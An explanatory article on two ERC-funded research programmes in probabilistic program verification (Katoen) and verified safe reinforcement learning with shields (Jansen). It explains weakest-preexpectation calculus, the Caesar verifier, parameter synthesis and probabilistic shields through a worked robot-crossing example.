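# Joost-Pieter Katoen and Nils Jansen: ERC-funded research on probabilistic verification and safe learning

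## What did the two grants fund, and what do Katoen and Jansen mean by safety?

Joost-Pieter Katoen and Nils Jansen are computer scientists who study systems in which chance plays a part. They work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property. Katoen holds a chair at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and a part-time professorship at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Jansen holds chairs at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany and Radboud University in the Netherlands. Each has won a large personal grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. Katoen's grant, FRAPPANT, ran from 2018 to 2024 and funded methods for proving how programs that make random choices behave. Jansen's grant, DEUCE, runs from 2023 to 2027 and funds work that combines formal verification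 with reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards.

Safety has a narrow meaning in both projects. Someone specifies a bad event in advance, and a proof shows that it cannot happen or gives an upper bound on its probability.

### The two researchers

Katoen came to probabilistic programs fairly late. As he told Kaminski (2023) in *On Research with Joost-Pieter Katoen*, his 1996 doctoral thesis was on concurrency, the theory of processes that run side by side. He took up model checking, a formal verification method in which an algorithm analyses all behaviours of a model, because his postdoctoral supervisor in Erlangen let him design a course and told him to do something new. In 2009 he visited Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan, whose book showed how to calculate symbolically with probabilistic programs. He had encountered the older,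 non-probabilistic version of that calculus as a young researcher in Eindhoven and found it "pretty abstract".

In 2026 the Royal Holland Society of Sciences and Humanities (KHMW in Dutch) gave Katoen a lifetime achievement award. The jury called him the driving force behind probabilistic model checking, which computes whether a system can fail and how likely it is to do so (KHMW, 2026). It singled out Storm, a model checker he built with collaborators, and *Principles of Model Checking*, the textbook he wrote with Christel Baier. One of the three jurors is a colleague at Aachen and another is a former dean at Twente, so their praise should be discounted somewhat, though hundreds of universities do use the textbook.

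Jansen is eighteen years younger than Katoen and trained at Aachen. His 2015 doctoral thesis was about finding bugs in systems that behave probabilistically, according to Radboud University's *Nils Jansen appointed Professor of Safe and Dependable Artificial Intelligence*. He stayed in Aachen for another year, moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2016 and to Radboud in 2017, and has held the Chair of Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods in Bochum since November 2023, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *ERC Starting Grant 2023*. He took up the Radboud chair in safe and dependable AI in September 2025.

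### A robot crossing a room

*Fewer bugs, more bytes*, from JARA, a research alliance between Aachen and Jülich, introduces Katoen's work with a robot that has to get from A to B without hitting anything. The same robot can help explain most of the terms. Suppose it must cross three stretches of floor to reach a door, and at every step it drives either fast or slow. The numbers here are invented.

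| Action | Advances to the next stretch | Slips and stays put | Collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states (the three stretches, the door, the collision), actions, and the probabilities of moving to each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions, such as "always drive fast". A safety specification is a precise statement of what must not happen, often with a limit on its probability. Here, it might be that the robot collides on at most 1% of crossings.

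A model checker calculates the probability of a collision by solving equations. Let x be the probability that a fast robot eventually clears one stretch. It can advance at once, or slip and face the same situation again, so x = 0.9 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.9/0.92, or about 0.978. The probability of clearing three stretches is then 0.978 cubed, about 0.936, so the robot collides on 6.4% of crossings. The same calculation for slow driving gives 0.6%, so only slow driving meets the specification. The calculation covers every possible run, however many times the wheels slip.

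An RL agent starts without the table. It drives, collects rewards and adjusts its policy. Suppose it loses one point per step and twenty per collision. It then loses 4.5 points on average if it always drives fast and 6.1 if it always drives slowly, so a competent learner ends up driving fast, with a collision risk more than six times the 1% limit. A penalty of 100 points would make slow driving the better choice, but the designer cannot work out the right penalty from the 1% limit, and the agent will still hit some furniture while it learns. *Verification mechanisms for reinforcement learning*, the DEUCE entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes this gap in RL, the lack of a general mechanism for keeping an agent within a safety specification.

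The slow crossing can also be written as a probabilistic program, a program that can make random choices:

```
position := 0; collided := false
while position < 3 and not collided:
    with probability 0.5:    position := position + 1
    with probability 0.499:  do nothing
    with probability 0.001:  collided := true
```

Many probabilistic languages can also condition a program's results on observed data. For example, a program might give equal probability to the first and second stretches, with a sensor that reads "table ahead" on 80% of readings from the first and 20% from the second. If the sensor then reads "table ahead", conditioning raises the probability of the first stretch from 50% to 80%.

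Unlike the MDP, the program can describe rooms of every length at once if the 3 is replaced by an unspecified number n. A model checker that explores a finite table has to check these rooms one length at a time. A proof about the program text can show that the robot collides with probability 1 − (0.5/0.501)ⁿ for any n, so the 1% limit holds for rooms of up to five stretches and fails for longer ones. Much of FRAPPANT was about getting computers to find such proofs.

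### What the grants were for

FRAPPANT ("Formal Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs: Breaking New Ground for Automation") was an ERC Advanced Grant, the type for established researchers. It ran from 1 November 2018 to 31 October 2024, according to RWTH Aachen University's *FRAPPANT*. The EU paid €2,491,250, all of it to RWTH Aachen, according to the funding record on CORDIS. The project's stated aim was "predictable probabilistic programming". Katoen argued for the grant on the grounds that probabilistic programs are short but very hard to understand, that people were starting to use them in robots, security and machine learning, and that programmers mostly had only statistical evidence that they worked.

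The difficulty is mathematical, so faster computers will not remove it. Running an ordinary program on a given input will eventually show that it halts, if it does, but otherwise the wait may never end. For a probabilistic program, the question is usually whether it halts with probability one. According to CORDIS's *Formal Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs*, the project's last report, this is as hard as determining whether an ordinary program halts on all inputs. No algorithm can answer it in general. The project focused on the many programs for which an algorithm can, and its results include an automated termination tool, made with TU Vienna, and the verifier Caesar, which checks proofs about expected outcomes.

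A separate grant, VERIPROB, then funded Caesar from 1 November 2024 to 30 April 2026, according to RWTH Aachen University's *VERIPROB*. It was an ERC Proof of Concept grant, which is for exploring the commercial use of earlier ERC research. The plan on CORDIS was to make the prototype usable outside the laboratory. The team would add automatic search for loop invariants (expressions that bound what a whole loop does) and program slicing, which isolates the parts of a program that matter to a property. They would also support Stan, a popular language for statistical modelling, and study the market. The project's recent publications include papers on invariant search and slicing, but none of the titles mentions Stan.

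DEUCE, "Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty", is an ERC Starting Grant, a type for early-career researchers. It is worth 1.5 million euros, according to VERSEN's *ERC Starting Grant for Nils Jansen* (2022). GSI's *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty*, a grant record in a German research centre's repository, lists its dates as 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2027. The grant began ten months before Jansen took up the Bochum chair, which now hosts it.

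The proposal names three obstacles to verifying RL, and the robot meets all of them once it leaves the invented table:

- Large state spaces. A robot with a camera has as many possible inputs as there are images, where the table had three stretches of floor.
- Continuous spaces. A real position is a pair of real numbers, and a model checker that works through a list of states cannot list them.
- Uncertain knowledge. Nobody knows that slow driving collides on exactly one step in a thousand.

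By mid-2025, according to CORDIS's *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty*, the project had a method for large spaces that does safe RL directly from pixels, and another for planning with many agents that each see only part of the situation. For continuous spaces, it had abstractions that replace the real numbers with finitely many regions, with a guarantee that relates the regions to the original system. Its work on uncertain knowledge included agents that decide when a sensor reading is worth the resources it takes. The report describes these as research results at conferences and in journals. It uses a robot exploring the real world as an example to explain the problem, but mentions no robot in service.

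### Which papers belong to which grant

Katoen's and Jansen's names often appear together, but CORDIS's publication lists for the two grants are mostly distinct. FRAPPANT's list, in CORDIS's *Formal Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs*, is mainly about programs, Markov models and policy synthesis, which means automatically constructing a policy that meets a specification. No title on it mentions shields, which block or replace an agent's actions when they are too risky according to a model. DEUCE's list, in CORDIS's *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty*, covers 2023 and 2024 and includes the shielding paper, "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability", by Steven Carr, Jansen, Sebastian Junges and Ufuk Topcu. It also includes the work on learning from fixed datasets and on robust MDPs, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in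 a given set.

A paper on a grant's publication list may report research that the grant mostly didn't fund, because ERC grants pay researchers, who also finish work they had already started. Carr and colleagues presented the shielding paper at the AAAI conference in February 2023, weeks after DEUCE began. Submissions were due the previous summer, so the grant can hardly have paid for most of that research. Shielding itself predates DEUCE, which reports being the first to apply it to RL for an agent that cannot see the full state. FRAPPANT's list also has an early paper, on programs that use pointers, which appeared in January 2019, two months into the grant. The list includes a 2022 journal article on Storm, a tool whose first conference paper appeared in 2017, and several papers by a FRAPPANT team member on nominal automata, a topic some way from probabilistic programs.

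The real link between Katoen and Jansen is parameter synthesis. If the 0.001 in the robot's table, the chance that a slow step ends in a collision, is replaced by an unknown p, and the chance of staying put shrinks to match, the probability of a collision during the crossing becomes 1 − (0.5/(0.5 + p))³. Parameter synthesis finds the values of p that keep this probability below 1%, which here are all those up to about 0.0017. Katoen and Jansen have written on this problem under both grants. FRAPPANT's list includes their "Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models: A Gentle Survey", a 2019 article on model repair and a 2022 article on uncertain parametric MDPs. DEUCE's list includes "Parameter synthesis for Markov models: covering the parameter space". Junges is a co-author of all four.

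### What each man means by safety

After the 2026 award, Katoen told the University of Twente (2026) that his group's methods find software errors before they can have "serious, and sometimes even catastrophic, consequences". His examples were a satellite that nobody can repair in orbit and a car that receives a wrong sensor signal or carries out a steering command incorrectly. The FRAPPANT proposal states, "Hard guarantees are called for."

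He contrasts this approach with simulation. In 2018 he told Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, that simulations give no hard guarantee and that in extreme situations one does not know how long to keep simulating. The same argument appears in the University of Twente's *Making 'uncertain software' predictable* (2018), with self-driving cars as the reason it matters. He is right about the guarantee. If a simulated robot crosses a room 1,000 times without a collision, we can be 95% confident only that it collides on fewer than about 0.3% of crossings. Lowering that figure to one in a million would take about three million collision-free runs. His remark about not knowing when to stop is less convincing, because standard statistics also gives the number of runs needed for a given level of confidence, although that number is impractically large for very rare failures.

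Jansen starts from the learning agent. The DEUCE report calls the project "one cornerstone of safe AI" and describes its approach as neurosymbolic, meaning that neural networks learn and symbolic methods such as model checking supply the guarantees. The abstract of a January 2026 talk, published in Lamarr Institute's *AI Colloquium with Prof. Dr. Jansen on “Safe Learning Systems”*, lists healthcare, transport and military systems as the safety-critical domains and describes uncertainty about the environment as one of the most fundamental challenges. His group distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains even when the exact odds are known, such as whether a robot's wheels will slip on a given step. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the odds, and more data reduces it.

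Although Katoen and Jansen share a vocabulary, Katoen wants to exclude statistical doubt from the argument, while Jansen accepts some because he works on systems whose probabilities nobody has specified. An agent that learns about such a system from data only ever has a sample, and a guarantee based on an unlucky sample may fail.

Neither man mentions language models, regulation or the loss of human control over advanced AI in these interviews, project texts and the talk abstract. RC Trust's announcement of Jansen's talk, *When AI must never fail* (2026), recommends it to policymakers concerned with regulation, but those are the organisers' words. The texts are few and short, so these omissions are weak evidence of what either man thinks. Still, neither man can be cited from them as saying that his grant contributes to those debates.

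### What a proof leaves out

The standard objection is that a proof covers only the stated property in the assumed model. If someone polishes the floor, so that slow driving causes a collision on one step in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the robot collides on 5.8% of crossings. The proof of 0.6% is still correct for the original floor, but it doesn't apply to the polished one. It also doesn't cover a dog that wanders in, because the model has no state for the dog, or a lamp cable that the robot rips out of the wall, because the specification doesn't count that as a collision.

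The best answer in either man's texts is the DEUCE proposal's requirement that guarantees be robust against imprecise knowledge of the environment, which means including the uncertainty in the model. Parameter synthesis has already shown how this works for the robot. The 1% limit holds for every collision chance up to 0.0017 per step, so the engineer doesn't have to assume the chance is 0.001 and can instead measure whether it is no higher than 0.0017 on the actual floor. I think this handles the polished floor well but doesn't address the dog or the cable at all. Jansen's talk abstract also mentions models that cover several possible environments, but someone still has to think of those environments.

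Katoen's work offers a different, partial answer. When verifying a program, researchers can prove properties of the source code itself, so there is no separate model of the software to get wrong. But the 0.001 in the robot's code is still a claim about a floor, and analysing the code can't check it. Somebody has to keep checking it once the robot is in use. Likewise, a University of York blog article says that if visibility or sensor confidence drops, an autonomous vehicle's system has to detect that its assumptions no longer hold and work out what that means for safe operation.

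The same dispute has gone on over a proposal for AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for AI systems that come with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the robot example, these are the MDP, the 1% limit and the model checker. The 2024 proposal extends to highly autonomous systems with general intelligence, whereas DEUCE deals with agents whose task and surroundings a researcher can write down or estimate from data.

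Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only replaces one problem with another, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proposal's side, asks how anyone would build a sound mathematical approximation of human psychology, which is a much harder question than the one about the floor. Defenders answer that the properties to prove can be narrow. One reader of Andrew Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* complained that Dickson attacked the idea of simulating whole human bodies, cell by cell, when the proposal was to check more limited questions. Because Katoen and Jansen have only ever asked limited questions, most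 of this criticism does not apply to their results, but the results are also small.

By 2025 there was fair agreement on the present limits of formal verification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. In November 2025 the British research funder ARIA (2025) explained changes to its Safeguarded AI programme, which pursues similar ideas. It had abandoned the selection for one part of the programme and was widening another from the control of physical systems to a general toolkit that also covers software and hardware.

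Proofs about software have since become much cheaper. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, predicts that AI coding agents will bring verification to infrastructure that was previously too expensive to verify, but says that verification cannot remove every risk.

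Choosing what to prove matters more when proofs are easy to produce. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications usually produces well-formed formulas, but much less often ones that mean what the person meant. A proof built on a formula with the wrong meaning can give false assurance. For example, if the instruction is to keep a robot from hitting anything on its way to the door, a translator might return a formula that forbids collisions only once the robot has arrived. A verifier would prove that formula even if the robot could still hit something on the way.

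## How can one prove what a program that makes random choices will do?

A probabilistic program can behave differently each time it runs, so a proof about it has to cover every possible sequence of random choices, and a program with a loop usually has infinitely many. Katoen's group deals with this by calculating averages over all runs at once, directly from the program text. The basic calculus dates from the 1980s. Katoen and his colleagues have added rules for loops, a theorem about the language for writing the averages, and software that checks the proofs.

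### Why the problem is hard

A program terminates almost surely if it stops with probability one. It may still have endless runs, as long as their total probability is zero. Three years before FRAPPANT began, Kaminski and Katoen proved in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it terminates almost surely, even for a single input.

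To see why, imagine trying every sequence of up to k coin flips and adding up the probabilities of the runs that have stopped. The total grows with k. If it ever passes 99%, a long enough search will show it. But almost-sure termination means that the total passes every threshold below 100%, and no finite search can confirm all of those.

The same search approximates an expected value from below. Kaminski and Katoen proved that no algorithm can do this from above for every program, since an unfinished run, however unlikely, might still end with an enormous value.

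A program can also terminate almost surely and still have an infinite average running time. The standard example is the symmetric random walk, in which a counter starts at 1 and moves up or down by 1 with each flip of a fair coin until it reaches 0. It gets there with probability one, but about 8% of runs are still going after 100 flips and 0.8% after 10,000. The share of unfinished runs shrinks so slowly that the average number of flips is infinite.

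Small changes to such programs can greatly change what they do. In an example from Katoen's lecture slides, *Dijkstra Goes Random* (2024), the counter goes up by 2 instead of 1. Let q be the probability that it ever falls by one level. It either falls at once or rises by two and then has to fall three levels, so q = ½ + ½q³. The relevant solution is about 0.618, so about 38% of runs never stop.

Two loops can also each have a finite average running time but take infinitely long on average when run one after the other. In another of Katoen's examples, the first loop starts with x = 1 and doubles x until a coin comes up tails, which takes two passes on average. The second loop counts x down to 0, which takes a finite time for any x. The average countdown is infinite because the first loop leaves x at 2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ, so every k adds 1 to the average.

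### Calculating backwards

In the 1970s Edsger Dijkstra showed how to work backwards through an ordinary program, from a condition that should hold at the end to the condition needed at the start. Dexter Kozen replaced these true-or-false conditions with numbers in the 1980s, and McIver and Morgan developed that idea into the calculus that Katoen's group uses. One picks a quantity f, such as the final value of x, and computes its weakest preexpectation, wp. This is the expected value of f after the program has run, as a function of the program's starting state.

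The rules follow the structure of the program. Here [b] is 1 if the condition b is true and 0 otherwise.

| Program | Weakest preexpectation of f |
|---|---|
| x := e | f with e in place of x |
| A; B | wp of A, applied to the wp of B for f |
| A with probability p, otherwise B | p · wp(A, f) + (1 − p) · wp(B, f) |
| if b then A else B | [b] · wp(A, f) + [not b] · wp(B, f) |
| while b do A | the least X with X = [not b] · f + [b] · wp(A, X) |

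Suppose a program adds 5 to x with probability 4/5 and otherwise sets x to 10. The expected final value of x is 4/5 · (x + 5) + 1/5 · 10, or 4x/5 + 6. To find the probability that x ends at 10, one applies the same method to [x = 10], which is 1 if x is 10 and 0 otherwise, and gets 4/5 · [x = 5] + 1/5. If x starts at 5, this equals 1, because both choices then give 10.

Loops are the hard part because after one pass the program faces the same loop again, so X appears on both sides of the equation. The equation can have many solutions, and the right one is the smallest. In principle, one can reach it by starting from X = 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After n applications, X accounts for exactly the runs that stop within n checks of the loop condition, so endless runs contribute nothing.

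### One loop, bounded from above

This loop counts how many times a fair coin comes up heads before the first tails:

```
while c = 1:
    with probability 1/2:  c := 0
    otherwise:             x := x + 1
```

To find the average value of x when the loop ends, starting from x = 0 and c = 1, the repeated calculation gives 0, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 11/16, 13/16 and so on. These numbers approach 1 but never reach it.

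A proof replaces the endless calculation with a guess and a single check. The guess here is the invariant I = x + [c = 1]. If the loop has already stopped, I equals x, which is the right answer. Otherwise, I equals x + 1, and one pass either sets c to 0, which lowers I to x, or adds 1 to x, which raises I to x + 2. The average of these two values is x + 1, so one pass preserves I on average.

By Park induction, that is enough to prove that the expected final x is at most x + [c = 1]. The repeated calculation starts at 0, which is at most I. Each pass keeps the result at most I, because a pass applied to something smaller than I gives at most what it gives for I. So the limit is also at most I. The rule works even if a pass lowers I, and it can be used without knowing whether the loop terminates.

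The same argument works for the robot's slow crossing. With k stretches of floor left, the guess for the probability of a collision is 1 − rᵏ, where r = 0.5/0.501. One step gives 0.5 · (1 − rᵏ⁻¹) + 0.499 · (1 − rᵏ) + 0.001, which simplifies to 1 − rᵏ for a room of any length.

### Why lower bounds need more

The mirror image of this rule does not hold, because a quantity that a pass preserves or raises is not always a lower bound. One counterexample is J = x + [c = 1] · (1 + 2ˣ). If the loop is still running, one pass leads either to x or to x + 2 + 2ˣ⁺¹. The average is x + 1 + 2ˣ, so the pass preserves J exactly. But when c = 1, J is 2 at x = 0, where the true answer is 1, and 1,035 at x = 10, where the true answer is 11.

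The surplus comes from runs that have not finished. After n passes, the probability that the loop is still running has halved n times, but the term 2ˣ has doubled n times, so their product never shrinks. J in effect counts a reward that only an endless run would collect. Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2019), in *Aiming Low Is Harder*, give this counterexample with a separate loop counter in the exponent, and then work out what a sound rule needs. Their basic requirements are that the loop body terminates almost surely, that f and the candidate bound are finite, and that a pass does not lower the candidate. In addition, one of these conditions must hold:

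- For each starting state, there is a fixed limit on the number of passes, and repeated passes keep the candidate finite.
- The expected number of passes is finite, the candidate equals f wherever the loop has stopped, one pass keeps it finite, and its expected change in one pass never exceeds some constant.
- Both f and the candidate stay below some constant, and the loop terminates almost surely.

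The coin loop takes two passes on average, and each pass raises or lowers I by exactly 1. So I is a lower bound as well as an upper bound, and the expected final x is exactly x + [c = 1]. The expected change in J is 1 + 2ˣ, which is unbounded, so the rule doesn't apply to J. The robot's formula is a probability and can't exceed 1, and the crossing ends almost surely, so 1 − rᵏ is also exact.

This is consistent with the hardness results, in which lower bounds were easier. A search can find lower bounds automatically by running the loop a finite number of times, though they usually fall short of the true value. An upper bound takes only one check once someone has guessed an invariant, but guessing the invariant is hard.

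Lower bounds are worth the effort needed to prove them. A guarantee that a randomised algorithm gives the right answer at least 99% of the time is a lower bound. A lower bound on running time can also prove that a program must take longer as a secret number grows, which would warn that an attacker who times the program could learn something about the secret.

However, they require a separate proof about termination. McIver, Morgan, Kaminski and Katoen published a rule for almost-sure termination in 2018. To apply it, one finds a quantity that is zero only when the loop has stopped and does not grow on average. Each pass through the loop must also have some chance of reducing the quantity by some amount, and neither the chance nor the amount may get smaller as the quantity approaches zero. For the symmetric random walk, the counter itself works, because it stays level on average and falls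 by 1 half the time.

### A language that is always rich enough

So far the invariants have been mathematical functions, but software needs them written in a fixed language. A true bound might then have a proof that relies on a function the language cannot express.

Batz, Kaminski and colleagues ruled this out in *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (2020). Their language has arithmetic, conditions, addition, multiplication by arithmetic expressions, and operators for the supremum and infimum (roughly, the largest and smallest value) over all choices of a variable. These last two make it surprisingly expressive. For example, it can express the square root of 2 as the supremum of all x with x · x < 2. They proved that if the language can express f, it can also express the weakest preexpectation of f for every program, including programs with loops. The proof covers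 programs with discrete random choices and variables that hold non-negative rational numbers. Stephen Cook had proved the counterpart for ordinary programs in 1978, and an earlier logic for probabilistic programs had not settled the question for loops.

FRAPPANT's final report on CORDIS calls this the project's "ground-breaking result". The theorem is strong, but it does not make verification automatic. To prove that g is a lower bound on an expected value, one can construct an expression h for the exact value and then check that g ≤ h. That check can be as hard as the original problem. If f is 1, then h is the probability that the program terminates, and checking 1 ≤ h means deciding almost-sure termination. The construction also encodes whole program runs as numbers, so h is nothing like the short invariants that people write by hand. The theorem does assure tool builders that a missing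 proof is never due to a limit of the language.

### Caesar

Caesar is the group's program for checking such proofs. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs*, and Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, describe the current version. The user writes the program in a language called HeyVL, together with the claim and the invariant. For the coin loop it looks roughly like this:

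```
@wp
coproc count_heads(start: UInt) -> (x: UInt)
    pre start + 1
    post x
{
    x = start
    var running: Bool = true
    @invariant(ite(running, x + 1, x))
    while running {
        var heads: Bool = flip(0.5)
        if heads { x = x + 1 } else { running = false }
    }
}
```

The keyword `coproc` is used to prove an upper bound, and `proc` a lower one. `post x` specifies the quantity of interest, and `pre start + 1` is the claimed bound. The invariant is again x + 1 if the loop is running and x if it isn't.

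The core of HeyVL has no loops, so Caesar first replaces the loop with a single copy of its body and the checks that Park induction requires. It then works backwards through the result to produce a formula in HeyLo, a logic whose formulas evaluate to numbers or infinity instead of true or false. It removes branches that can't occur and as many suprema and infima as it can, then passes the formula to Z3, a general-purpose solver. In this example, Z3 must prove, among other things, that ½(x + 2) + ½x ≤ x + 1 for every x. Z3 can confirm the formula, find values that make it false, or fail to reach an answer.

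A check can fail even when the claim is true. Suppose the user forgets that the loop stops and writes x + 1 as the invariant for both cases. This is a true upper bound, but one pass turns it into x + 1.5. The check by Park induction therefore fails, and Caesar warns that the invariant might not be inductive. The user can repair the invariant or switch to another built-in rule, k-induction, which considers several passes together. With two passes, the check of x + 1 succeeds because the first pass has already lowered the bound for stopped runs to x.

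Caesar lets users combine rules freely, so they can choose a combination that proves nothing, such as the naive lower-bound rule. The 2026 version marks these combinations as unsound. It can also translate some programs into MDPs and pass them to Storm, which needs no invariant but works on finite models.

Other new features help to explain results. *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (2025) applies program slicing in three ways. If verification fails, Caesar can delete statements to find a smaller program whose errors are all errors of the original, which narrows down where the problem is. If verification succeeds, it can find a smaller program whose proof is enough to verify the original, which shows which parts the proof didn't need. It can also suggest simplifications that preserve a program's verification, such as replacing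 a loop with an `if`. Such a hint may reveal that the specification is too weak to require the loop.

Schröer and colleagues report that Caesar checked most programs almost instantly in the group's own tests. People had already supplied the invariants, so these times leave out the slowest part of the job, which is finding them. The programs were mostly textbook algorithms and protocols. One was a protocol by Michael Rabin for deciding which of several competing processes may proceed. It picks exactly one with probability at least 2/3, if endless runs count as successes. The main example in 2026 is a protocol that resends lost packets. If each attempt fails 1% of the time, the bound on the probability of giving up is 1 − (1 − 0.01ᵗ)ⁿ for n packets and t tries each. For 1,000 packets and three tries, that is about 0.1%.

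The 2026 paper has no new measurements because, Schröer and colleagues explain, the field lacks a stable set of benchmark programs. Without one, nobody can say how often Caesar would fail on programs its developers did not choose. Students at a summer school and in two lecture courses have used Caesar and told the developers informally that it helped them. The paper reports no industrial use.

### What people still have to supply

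The user of Caesar has to translate the program into HeyVL, state the property, choose a proof rule for each loop and find the invariant. Finding the invariant is usually the hardest of these tasks, and the one researchers have tried most to automate. Once these tasks are done, Z3 can always decide the check for the simplest rules if the program and bounds are linear.

*Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants* (Batz, Chen and colleagues, 2022) finds invariants by proposing candidates and learning from those that fail. For the coin loop, one might fix the shape x + a · [c = 1] and search for a. Setting a = 0 fails because one pass raises the average by ½. In general, a pass leads to an average of x + ½ + a/2, which is no more than x + a if a is at least 1. So the search ends with a = 1, which gives the same invariant as before.

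Their tool handles programs with infinitely many states. They report that it can beat the leading probabilistic model checkers on some programs and is competitive with specialised tools for finding invariants and bounding running times. A search of this kind fails whenever no invariant of the chosen shape exists. For example, a search that tries only linear formulas cannot find the robot's formula for rooms of every length, because that formula has k in the exponent.

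Caesar now has slicing, one of the additions that VERIPROB planned. But the May 2026 paper, which appeared just after the grant ended, still lists invariant search as future work, now with language models as one possible source of guesses at invariants. It also lists translation from other probabilistic languages.

VERIPROB also meant to support Stan, whose models rely heavily on continuous distributions. These pose a further difficulty because the weakest preexpectation of a continuous choice is an integral. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (2025) replaces the integral with a finite sum. For example, the average of x² for x uniform between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Cutting the interval into ten slices and using the largest value in each gives an upper bound of 0.385, and using the smallest gives a lower bound of 0.285. More slices tighten both bounds. The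 method has given bounds for a sum of several uniform random numbers, but Schröer and colleagues still expect continuous sampling to make larger machine-learning projects difficult.

A sampling algorithm should produce a particular distribution. A bound on an average is not enough to prove that it does, because two very different distributions can have the same average. *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants* (2025) therefore uses invariants that describe distributions instead of single expected values.

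### Programs that run side by side

FRAPPANT dealt with sequential programs, which do one thing at a time, and its final report names concurrent programs as the next challenge. In a concurrent program, a scheduler decides which part runs next, and its decisions can depend on the results of earlier random choices. Suppose one part flips a coin that gives 0 or 1, another sets y to 0, and a third sets y to 1. The program fails if y matches the coin at the end. If the order is fixed in advance, the program fails half the time. But a scheduler that runs the coin flip first can then order the other two parts so that the program always fails.

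A proof has to hold for the worst scheduler, but not for one that never lets some part run. Constantin Enea, Rupak Majumdar and colleagues, who are outside Katoen's group, have developed a rule for proving termination under schedulers that are fair in this sense. They used Caesar to prove that Michael Ben-Or's well-known algorithm, by which separate computers reach agreement, terminates almost surely. So Caesar can already check some proofs about concurrent algorithms if someone encodes the right rule by hand. This work has less theory to support it than work on sequential programs does. The completeness theorem does not cover choices that are neither random nor fixed by the program, such as a scheduler's, and Batz and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious how to include them.

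## How does a shield restrict a learning agent, and what does it guarantee?

A shield blocks a learning agent from taking actions that are too risky according to a model. In the three-stretch room, a strict shield would allow the robot to drive only slowly but leave it free to learn everything else, such as which route is quickest. The designer no longer has to find a penalty that makes the agent careful, and the protection starts with the first training run, when the agent has not yet learned anything.

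A shield can guarantee that a bad event never happens in the model if the specification forbids the event outright. The guarantee is weaker when the specification only limits the event to some small probability. The probabilistic shields that Jansen helped to introduce do not enforce such a limit, and a 2026 theorem shows that a shield that always enforces one must sometimes block safe policies.

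### From safe strategies to shields

Katoen and Jansen worked on this problem with three colleagues before either had his ERC grant. Their paper, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges et al., 2015), considers an agent that must discover the cost of its actions by trying them. The method first computes a permissive strategy, which allows the agent a set of actions in each state instead of a single one. The agent then explores only within these sets and learns the lowest-cost behaviour they contain.

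The word "shield" comes from work on systems without chance that Roderick Bloem and others in Graz published in 2015. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to RL in 2018. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview that Jansen co-wrote and DEUCE partly funded, explains the construction as a game in which the environment tries to make the agent fail. An algorithm marks all the bad states, then repeatedly marks any state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, whatever the agent does. The shield allows exactly the actions certain to keep the agent in unmarked states.

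Within the model, this shield prevents every bad event and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. But it does not distinguish a one-in-a-billion collision from a likely one. In the robot's room, even slow driving can end in a collision, so the algorithm marks every stretch of floor as unsafe and no such shield exists.

### The δ rule

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, which first circulated as a preprint in 2018, replaced the game with an MDP. One of their test cases was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They built the shield in four steps:

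1. Estimate how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes.
2. Build a safety-relevant MDP, which leaves out everything that has no bearing on safety. The positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts matter, but the remaining dots do not. For one maze, this cut the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².
3. For each state s and action a, compute Q(s,a), the lowest achievable risk of being caught if Pac-Man takes a now and plays as safely as possible afterwards. The smallest of these values in a state is V(s).
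4. Choose a number δ between 0 and 1, and allow an action if δ · Q(s,a) is at most V(s).

Katoen's model checker Storm does the third step. A standard method for such calculations gives every bad state a risk of 1 and every other state 0, then repeatedly updates each state's risk from the risks of the states that can follow it. This is like the repeated calculation for loops in probabilistic programs, with a choice of the safest action added. Even 10¹² states are too many to calculate at once, so the researchers looked only ten moves ahead, treated each ghost separately and ran many smaller calculations of about a million states.

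With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. With δ = 0.3, an action may be up to 3⅓ times as risky as the safest one. The rule always leaves at least one action available, whereas a fixed limit on risk could block every action in a state that is already dangerous.

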